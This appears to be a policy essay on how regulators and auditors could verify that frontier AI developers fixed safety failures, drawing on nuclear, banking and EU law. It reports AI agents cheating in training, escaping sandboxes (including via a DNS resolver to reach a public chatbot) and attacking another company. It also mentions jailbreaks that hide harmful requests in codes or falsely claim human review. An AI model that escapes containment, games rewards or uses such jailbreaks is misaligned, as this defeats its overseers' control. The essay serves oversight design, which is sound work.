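Moving inspectors to another site limits the time they have to grow attached, and brings in someone who may question what a predecessor had stopped noticing. It also throws away knowledge. The GAO found in 1983 that a resident inspector typically needs one to two years to get to know a plant, so much of a short posting goes on learning:

| Length of posting | Share spent learning if it takes one year | Share spent learning if it takes two years |
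|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 20% | 40% |
| 7 years | 14% | 29% |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has repeatedly changed how long a resident inspector may stay at one site. According to Callan (1997), *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, it started with a three-year limit, raised it to five years in 1981, dropped fixed limits in 1984 after criticism from the GAO, and restored the five-year limit in 1988. It then began moving to seven years, partly because delaying relocations for two years would save $1.75 million. Callan asserts that the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective but offers no measurement of this.

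His figures also suggest that the limit was not the main reason for lost experience. In November 1997, residents below senior level had been at their current site for an average of only 1.36 years. Thirty-nine inspectors (22%) had left the resident programme in the previous financial year, and 17 of them had left the NRC. Better pay or faster promotion might have kept more experience than a longer limit.

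AI supervisors would need a limit shorter than seven years, because a developer's systems change so much that knowledge of them goes out of date sooner. Three years might be enough, with departures staggered so that a team never loses most of its experience at once.

Outside reviewers can catch inspectors' errors without moving any staff, as the panel that disagreed with the inspectors at Columbia did. Horizontal reviews, which compare several firms, can do the same. An examiner who has seen only one bank may accept a plan that would look weak beside three others. The Federal Reserve's new principles discourage horizontal reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits exceed the costs. Barr thinks this is a mistake, and the case for horizontal reviews seems even stronger in AI, where nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. A single team could use the same methods to test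 network isolation at every leading developer.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee frontier AI developers much as they oversee banks. Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees. They could begin with informal advice and, if necessary, delay a release, order changes or revoke a licence.

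His main argument is that governments do not yet know which rules to write. A detailed rule about refusal training could be obsolete in a year, whereas a supervisor who understands the developer can change the questions they ask. Wills acknowledges that discretion can be arbitrary, that companies may not know what they have to do, and that supervisors who hold sensitive information become targets for hackers. Supervisors may also defer too much to an industry that pays far better than the government does. In a longer article, he proposes countermeasures, including moving supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and assigning someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

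Michael Bennett thinks continuous access to information and a team dedicated to one company matter more for supervision than a desk in the company's offices. He finds the resident inspector people tend to picture misleading. Nuclear inspectors need to walk around a plant because its hazards are physical, but most of what a bank examiner needs is in documents and data, and British bank supervisors generally do not have permanent places in the banks. Bennett expects AI to be closer to banking, with visits for work that is too sensitive to do elsewhere, such as examining a model's weights.

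Bennett argues that keeping regulator staff on site, though expensive, makes sense when companies have strong reasons to game fixed rules, their systems are hard to understand, dangers can develop quickly, accidents would do great harm, and there are few companies to watch. He thinks frontier AI meets all these conditions. He concedes that nuclear power and banking may have got their on-site inspectors for political reasons, so their example does not prove that the approach works.

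Placing 20 supervisors at each of five developers would take 100 people, fewer than the NRC's 150 resident inspectors. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to spend annually on its evaluation programme with Accenture. As with auditors, it would be harder to recruit them than to pay them.

OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 are a useful test of Bennett's view. A supervisor who automatically received every severe alert would have known about the takeover of the repository on 27 June without being on site. A dedicated team, also working off site, would have known that the repository was shared and could have asked on 6 July what had changed besides the software. But Bennett may undervalue being in the building, because only some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board, and people mention that kind of thing more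 readily over lunch than in a weekly report.

He is probably right about priorities. Under a good arrangement for checking fixes, supervisors would have permanent access to alerts, lists of running jobs and records of changes, and would regularly visit unannounced to test sandboxes by attacking them and to talk to staff. They would also need authority over what happens inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so a power to delay public releases would not have stopped them. To stop them, supervisors would have needed the power to keep the cybersecurity tests switched off after 4 July.

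## Independence, expertise and ways to combine them

An auditor who depends on a developer may know enough to find a failed fix but have reasons to play it down. Government staff have fewer such reasons but may not know enough to find it. If either happens, people outside the developer won't learn that the failure remains.

The chance that a verifier reports a failed fix is the chance of finding the failure multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found. A hypothetical expert auditor who wants to keep the developer as a client might find 80% of failed fixes but report only half of those, or 40% of the total. A regulator with less expertise who finds only 50% but reports 90% of those would report 45% of the total.

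- Auditor alone: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- Regulator alone: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Both, if their errors are independent: 1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.67

Because the two chances multiply, raising the lower one increases the total more than raising the higher one by the same amount. Adding 20 percentage points to the auditor's chance of reporting raises the total from 0.40 to 0.56, while adding them to its chance of finding raises the total only to 0.50. A reporting rate of 50% may also be too high, since the Gujarat auditors whom factories chose and paid reported roughly one in eight of the plants that broke the dust limit.

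Two verifiers help much less if both rely on evidence the company selected. Suppose the company gives them the same set of transcripts, and half the time the set contains no trace of the fault. All the figures above then halve. The second verifier adds 11 percentage points instead of 22, and the auditor and regulator together would report only 34% of failed fixes, fewer than the regulator alone would report with full access. If the regulator can search the company's records itself while the auditor still works from the selection, the two would together report 56%. Before paying for a second verifier, it is therefore worth making sure that at least one can choose its own evidence.

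Extra verifiers also raise more false alarms. If two verifiers each independently reject 5% of good fixes, a developer with a good fix has nearly a 10% chance of at least one rejection. The harm is small if a rejection leads to another look, but large if it automatically stops a training run for months.

### Three steps for choosing an auditor

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), offer a method for deciding whether public or private auditors should do a job. They compared nine existing regimes, all but one of them in the United States:

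- certification of civil aircraft
- authorisation of devices that emit radio signals
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the power grid
- large online platforms (in the EU)
- audits of public companies' annual reports
- risk monitoring of financial securities
- approval of medical software

Public bodies do much of the auditing in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where a mistake could kill many people and the evidence is sensitive. Private parties do most of it for radio devices, because there are far too many devices for officials to test and a bad one does little harm. From such comparisons, Stein and colleagues derive three steps:

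1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm is great or poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is difficult, or if the auditor has to see dangerous information. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
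3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits the first two answers.

They conclude that, for advanced AI, public bodies should be directly involved in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals or other sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, most security audits and simple benchmarks. They estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this.

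The steps are sensible, but the evidence behind them is limited. The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the division succeeds, so it counts effective and ineffective audit regimes equally. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their staffing estimate as a rough first attempt. They also leave out what happens after an audit, including enforcement and most of the work of checking fixes.

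### Applying the steps to fixes

Three of the changes that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack show where the method works and where it needs adapting.

| Promised change | Likely auditor under the three steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rewarding agents for cheating in training | A public body, or experts it appoints | The work needs rare skills that few public bodies have |
| Isolate high-risk sandboxes | Private security auditors under public oversight | No standard test exists for containing a frontier agent, and the findings could show others how to break out |
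| Pause work after a severe alert | Private governance auditors under public oversight | Staff may not speak frankly to an auditor their employer chose |

The method sorts audits by type, but a serious failure usually involves several types. If a public body checked the training while two private firms checked the sandboxes and the alert procedure, all three might pass their own part without anyone checking whether an agent that still cheats occasionally could get through a weakness in the sandbox before staff respond. One verifier needs to be responsible for the overall conclusion, even if others do some of the tests.

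How critical a fix is should also depend on what would happen if it failed. The wrong response to an alert preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule about who answers alerts can be critical even though it looks like ordinary governance. The first step would work better if it sent the most dangerous failures to a public body, whatever kind of evidence they involve, and left minor ones to private auditors.

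Under the second step, the retest would go to whoever already knows the failure, which for OpenAI's monitoring means METR and Redwood Research. A public body could appoint them to retest the patches but make the final decision itself.

### What the US and UK institutes can do now

The American body best placed for this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models that developers share voluntarily. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as it did in each of the previous two years. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for 20 people, leaving nothing for computing power. The model credits that outside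 investigators used up at OpenAI in August would have cost 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. At $500,000 a person, that would pay for 200 people, which is within the range Stein and colleagues suggest.

Pay is only part of the difficulty in recruiting experts to government. Most US federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000, a fraction of what frontier developers pay experienced researchers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". Many of the most suitable people will have worked for a developer, and that can count against them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed the centre's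 new director, Collin Burns, in April after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but well below what developers pay. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers. According to Transformer, it nevertheless has more influence within its own government than CAISI does, partly because its chief technology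 officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

CAISI's findings are not binding. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested the model concerned days earlier, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. That month the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry.

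A government verifier can therefore be independent of the company but not free to report what it finds. In the invented example, the regulator reported 90% of the failures it found. If political superiors held back enough findings to cut that to 30%, its overall rate would drop from 0.45 to 0.15, far below that of the auditor that wanted to keep its client.

### Faults that both institutes helped to fix in 2025

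Both institutes have shown that they can find faults and help check fixes when a developer gives them access. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and found two new security flaws. Each had looked harmless because of other protections, but CAISI's testers combined them with a trick that took over the agent. This would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

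The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and details that attackers would not normally have. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its rule enforcement or the training of its filters, and the institute tested the strengthened safeguards again.

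Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters on its Claude models over many months. Some attacks hid harmful requests in codes, and others falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed the request. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses, but one attack worked so broadly that the company restructured the safeguards.

This is good evidence that public bodies can contribute expertise. Repeated access also let them find variants they would have missed in a single retest. But the accounts come from the companies, which chose what to share and what to publish. The work also concentrated on protections around products, which are easier for outsiders to retest than changes to how a model learns. CAISI's role may have shrunk since then. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute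 found and none that CAISI found.

### Private evaluators with government backing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should get private evaluators into frontier developers instead of sending its own staff. They would investigate incidents and also keep a permanent presence inside each company. He gives four reasons:

- The government lacks the necessary experts, while the evaluators are already at the front of their field and can hire quickly.
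- Several departments are competing to control AI policy. Expertise built up in one could go to waste if another wins, but private evaluators could work for any of them.
- Evaluators already know the developers' staff and how they talk. If officials from the National Security Agency joined a company's Slack channel, he thinks it would go quiet.
- Putting officials inside private companies is too intrusive. An outside organisation puts some distance between the companies and the state.

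The state of CAISSI makes Leicht's point about expertise hard to dispute. The familiarity he values may help evaluators find a failed fix, but it may also make them reluctant to report it. He replies that this danger is greater now, while developers can choose whether to admit anyone, and that evaluators could be less friendly once the government requires access. He accepts that some social capture would remain and that the government would need its own staff to oversee the evaluators. He thinks overseeing them would still be easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. This seems right, since officials could recheck a sample of the evaluators' work.

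His plan is weaker on what form the government's backing would take. He expects no legislation soon, so he would start by having a senior official phone a chief executive and ask the company to let evaluators in. He calls this objectionable but thinks companies would comply. A call could get investigators in faster than a new law, but checking a fix can take many months, and officials may have lost interest by then. They might also never call a company that is on good terms with the White House.

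Licensing auditors would last longer. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, proposes that the government license private auditors and either require the largest developers to be certified by them or reward those that are. Rewards could include some protection from lawsuits or a chance to sell to the government. According to Leicht, a few states, including California, have adopted a version of this, in which they license private bodies called independent verification organisations to assess developers.

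The essay argues that private auditors can pay more than government, get computing power faster and try out new methods. It acknowledges the objection that they would mostly be checking a developer against its own safety framework, and replies that nobody yet knows how to write a much better one. The objection is less serious when auditors are checking a fix, because the failure itself suggests a standard. If agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked another company, an auditor doesn't need the developer's framework to test whether agents can still do that.

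### Mandatory government review

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a government agency to have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the agency's role to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wants mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or AI-accelerated AI development.

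Only a government can compel a company to admit inspectors, hand over records, and stop using a system until a fix works. OpenAI's proposal does not go that far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, and that most of the institutions the plan depends on do not exist yet.

The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what such powers can and cannot do. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed after flight-control software, relying on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. While Boeing worked on a fix, the FAA let the planes keep flying with new instructions for pilots. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and the FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. The FAA checked the new design,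 required more pilot training and made test flights before it let the planes fly again.

Grounding the 737 MAX gave the FAA time to check the fix properly. But the FAA had left much of the original safety assessment to Boeing employees, and it did not ground the planes after the first crash, although it had the power to. An AI agency with 20 experts would probably depend on developers even more.

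Government decisions can also be arbitrary. In June 2026, when GPT-5.6 was limited to a small set of companies at the government's request, Hyperdimensional complained that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. A developer can't prove that it has fixed a problem when there are no closure criteria to meet. A law with published criteria and deadlines for decisions would prevent much of this. Anthropic's framework calls for legislation, though Anthropic (2026) admits that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that the company is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

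Critics also fear that big developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, and smaller companies don't. This disadvantage matters less for checking fixes than for approving every new model, because a small developer would have its fixes checked only after a serious failure.

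### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal that falls between private auditing and government control. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

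Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a similar body for frontier AI, funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would start by designing tests with developers and later write held-out tests without them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

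The best argument for a single industry-funded body is practical. Industry money could pay for competitive salaries and enough computing power for large tests, and the body would see every developer's models. If it found a way around one company's filter, it could quickly try the same method on the others. Developers would also find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

Hassabis says little about fixes, except that developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. He does not say who would decide that a vulnerability was gone. Thirty days is probably enough to rerun the tests a model has failed, but not to learn whether a fix survives further training. A review before release would also miss models that are only used internally.

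Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body like FINRA could work but identify several gaps. They compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities paid for the ratings. FINRA tries to limit this influence by having more public than industry members on its board, but those members' interests can change. They also note that access to models is currently up to each company, and that allied governments may not trust an American body funded by American companies.

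Their main remedy is to separate three jobs:

- Organisations with no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Developers could pay for shared testing equipment and software.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations.

They also propose multi-year agreements covering both funding and access, to internal models as well as released ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is probably their most useful suggestion for checking fixes, because a developer could otherwise let a verifier find a fault and then end the arrangement before the retest.

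Frontier AI also has fewer companies than brokerage. No single brokerage firm contributes much of FINRA's budget, and the law requires firms that deal with the public to join. A voluntary body funded equally by five AI developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left, which is another reason to make the fees compulsory.

### The skilled person in British finance

British financial regulators have combined private expertise with public authority for more than 20 years. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report on a firm by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, law firm or accountancy firm. They can use these reports to diagnose a problem, prevent one, or check how a firm is fixing one.

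Suppose a bank's software has failed to flag suspicious payments, and the bank says it has corrected the fault. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doubts this. It could proceed as follows:

1. The FCA sets the scope, for example whether the new software catches the kinds of payment the old one missed, and whether the bank has reviewed past payments.
2. The bank proposes a skilled person for the FCA to approve, or the FCA appoints one itself. It keeps a panel of firms with experience in different subjects.
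3. The bank pays in either case and must give the skilled person all reasonable help.
4. The skilled person reports to the FCA and can raise concerns with it directly during the work. The bank usually sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors.
5. The FCA decides what the bank has to do next.

The FCA orders several dozen of these reviews in a typical year. A narrow one may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a very large one many millions. The bank still pays the reviewer, and often proposes it, so the reviewer still has a reason to please the bank. But the bank can't narrow the scope on its own or keep the report from the FCA, and a reviewer that wants more of this work also has to keep the FCA's confidence.

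One of the largest uses of the power was to check remediation. In 2012 the regulator found that banks had mis-sold complicated interest rate products to small businesses. The banks agreed to review past sales and pay compensation, with skilled persons checking their decisions. Customers received about £2.2 billion. But the regulator had agreed with the banks to leave out customers it considered more sophisticated, who accounted for roughly a third of the sales, so the skilled persons could do nothing for them. John Swift, a senior lawyer who led an independent review of the scheme, concluded in 2021 that the regulator should not have excluded these customers, but the FCA disagreed.

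Skilled person reviews can also be slow and secretive. In January 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty. The FCA received the final report in September 2016. The full report became public only in February 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a similar power under section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023. It can appoint a skilled person to examine an online service, or require the service to appoint one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. The service pays and has to cooperate. The report can cover a suspected breach of the company's duties, or the risk of one and how to reduce it. For instance, Ofcom could make X pay for a specialist to retest its restrictions on the sexualised images that people make with Grok and share on the platform. Ofcom must get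 a skilled person's report before it takes the especially intrusive step of requiring a service to use particular technology to detect terrorist or child abuse material.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can require more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic and the public | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Evaluators under Leicht's plan | Government officials or the company | Unsettled; possibly government contracts | Government | Government, informally at first |
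| Body proposed by Hassabis | The body does the review, with help from outside auditors | Mostly industry | The body | The body, once review is mandatory |
| Skilled person, FCA | The firm with FCA approval, or the FCA | The firm | The FCA | The FCA |
| Skilled person, Ofcom | The service with Ofcom's approval, or Ofcom | The service | Ofcom | Ofcom, if the service has breached its duties |

### A skilled person for AI fixes

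The closest existing power over AI developers is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. CAISI and the UK institute have no comparable power. A regulator with such a power could write the closure criteria for a fix, appoint whichever evaluator knew most about the failure, and charge the developer for the check. A staff of 20 or 30 could supervise far more checks this way than if they carried them out themselves.

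How well this works depends on what the evaluator must hand over. In the invented example, the auditor and the regulator together find 90% of failed fixes, because the regulator catches half of the 20% that the auditor misses. If the auditor must give the regulator all its results, including raw transcripts, the regulator can report 90% of those, or 81% of all failed fixes. If the auditor sends only a report and softens half its findings, the total falls to 63%, slightly less than if the two had worked separately and each published its own conclusions.

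The table shows the effect of also letting the auditor publish, and of a regulator whose political superiors suppress most of its findings.

| Arrangement | Failed fixes reported if the regulator reports 90% of what it knows | If it reports 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 40% | 40% |
| Regulator alone | 45% | 15% |
| Both, working and publishing separately | 67% | 49% |
| Auditor gives the regulator everything; only the regulator publishes | 81% | 27% |
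| Auditor gives the regulator everything and can also publish | 85% | 55% |

Giving the auditor a right to publish raises the share of failed fixes that come to light by only four percentage points if the regulator is free to speak, but doubles it if the regulator isn't. British skilled persons normally have no such right, but an American version would need one, given what has happened to CAISI's reports. The auditor could wait a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to let the developer close any hole before others learn of it, and then publish which closure criteria the fix had met.

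## Who declares a failure fixed, and what follows if it is not

Handling a failure involves three separate powers: to order a remedy, to verify it, and to grant closure, which usually means letting the company resume whatever it had stopped. A verifier's report does not close a case by itself. If a team attacks a repaired sandbox 300 times and gets out once, someone still has to decide whether one escape is acceptable, and whether agents may use the sandbox in the meantime.

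Different bodies can hold these powers. In a British skilled person review, the regulator orders the work, a private firm does the checking, and the regulator decides what happens next. One body can also hold all three, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely did before the Davis-Besse restart. That worked fairly well, partly because the commission earned nothing when the reactor restarted. A developer that holds all three is in a much worse position to judge. Each day of delay costs it money and gives its rivals a day's advantage, so even sincere staff will feel pressure to decide that they have seen enough evidence. OpenAI held all three when it paused its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

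### OpenAI's first pause

After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then went through the other workloads one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

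OpenAI set loose conditions for starting the large run. It would first do smaller-scale training to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it did not specify how much evidence it wanted or what result would keep the run on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but names no outside body that checked them or approved the restart.

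OpenAI did have some relevant evidence. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking in July, and planted tempting targets in the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, never did. The comparison is well designed because the older model's behaviour shows that the test can provoke the failure. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, so outsiders can't estimate how often Astra might still do it. The large run was also meant for future versions of Astra, and a good result for today's version is limited evidence about what more training will produce.

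OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, and on 18 August many workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The company was clearly trying to fix the problem, but no one was in a position to tell it that it had not finished.

### The second pause

The next escape came 23 days after the restart. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it discovered that its environment's DNS resolver, which turns website names into network addresses, could reach the public internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered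 a question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more.

The harm was slight, and OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. But it showed that two of the August changes had not worked as OpenAI expected. The company had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet, but one gap in DNS filtering was enough. It had also introduced the 30-minute rule for pausing work after a top-priority alert. This run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was top-priority, which is unclear, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows. A few mock incidents in August might have exposed the staff's confusion sooner.

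By 25 September, OpenAI had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It made resuming conditional on validating that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. In a public statement in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it was vaguer, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also gave up training the model involved, although the scoring program had correctly penalised the behaviour. It deserves some credit for this, since neither condition required it.

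The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The 11 days appear to count from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause could have lasted as little as six days.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries. OpenAI then patched the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It concluded that none of the routes to the internet it had found was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors.

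That is a much lower standard than having no escape route. OpenAI had promised to carry out red-teaming but not to pass it, so the escapes delayed the restart only for as long as the repairs took. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions a second round of attacks on the patched systems, though OpenAI may have carried one out. A requirement that attackers fail for ten working days would have ruled out a restart on 1 October, because there were only eight working days between the incident and that date.

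No outside body is known to have judged whether OpenAI met its conditions. METR and Redwood Research published findings about its monitoring in October, but these covered the system on or before 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. Two settings could also switch monitoring off for new agents. OpenAI's August rules should have closed much of this gap by requiring monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at Sol's level or above. An obvious first task for an outside verifier would be to measure the coverage again.

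### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission all three powers over the most capable general-purpose models. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The relevant articles work as follows:

- Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.
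- Article 92, under which the Commission can send independent experts to evaluate a model, also lets it demand access, including to source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

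After a failure, the Commission *may* send someone independent to check the fix, but nothing obliges it to. Under Article 93, if a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could close the matter before anyone has carried out the fix, let alone tested it. Binding commitments are much better than a blog post because breaking them can lead to a fine, but the Commission would need to include an outside test in them.

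Article 2 also leaves a gap in coverage because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the internal model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest and was on sale.

Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, developers send an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer decides when the incident is resolved.

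The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has a stricter procedure. Article 75 has applied since 16 November 2022. It takes effect when the Commission formally finds that a very large platform or search engine has broken the special duties for services of that size:

1. The platform must submit an action plan with measures that would end the infringement.
2. The plan must include an independent audit of whether the platform has carried out the other measures. It has to name the auditor and set out the audit's method and timing.
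3. A board of national regulators has one month to give an opinion.
4. The Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient, and sets a period for carrying it out.
5. The platform sends the audit report to the Commission, which can take further action if the fix is inadequate.

Of the laws discussed here, this is the only one that clearly requires an independent check of a fix. It also sensibly leaves verification to the auditor and the decision to the Commission. The platform still picks and pays the auditor, although the auditor cannot have sold it other services in the previous 12 months and the fee cannot depend on the result. If the Commission found that X had failed in its duty to reduce the risks of Grok's sexualised images, X would have to pay for an audit of its new restrictions rather than simply announce them, as it did in January 2026.

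The main weakness of this process is that it is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first decision, with a €120 million fine, in December 2025. It gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan on two of the infringements. With the two months for the board and the Commission, about six months could pass between the decision and the start of the fix. OpenAI had an attack, two pauses and two restarts in less time than that.

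### California's laws and bills

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers do not have to describe a fix in the report, and nobody independent has to check one.

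The law can still help indirectly. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it responds to critical incidents. If the framework said that an outsider would retest every serious fix, skipping a retest would break the law. Developers have little reason to make that commitment unless customers or regulators ask for it. OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53, including mandatory monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. That would make incidents like those of the summer easier to spot, but it has less to do with fixing them.

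Two other California bills address who would do the verifying. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Leicht counts California among the states that have since adopted some form of licensing for such bodies. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency that publishes a register and takes reports of misconduct.

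Both ideas could make it easier to find a competent and reasonably honest verifier. But licensing auditors does not oblige anyone to call one in after a failure. Certification could make matters worse if a developer kept its legal protection while a serious fault remained unfixed. Suspending that protection until an outsider had confirmed the fix would give the developer a strong incentive to repair the fault quickly.

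### The FRONTIER Act

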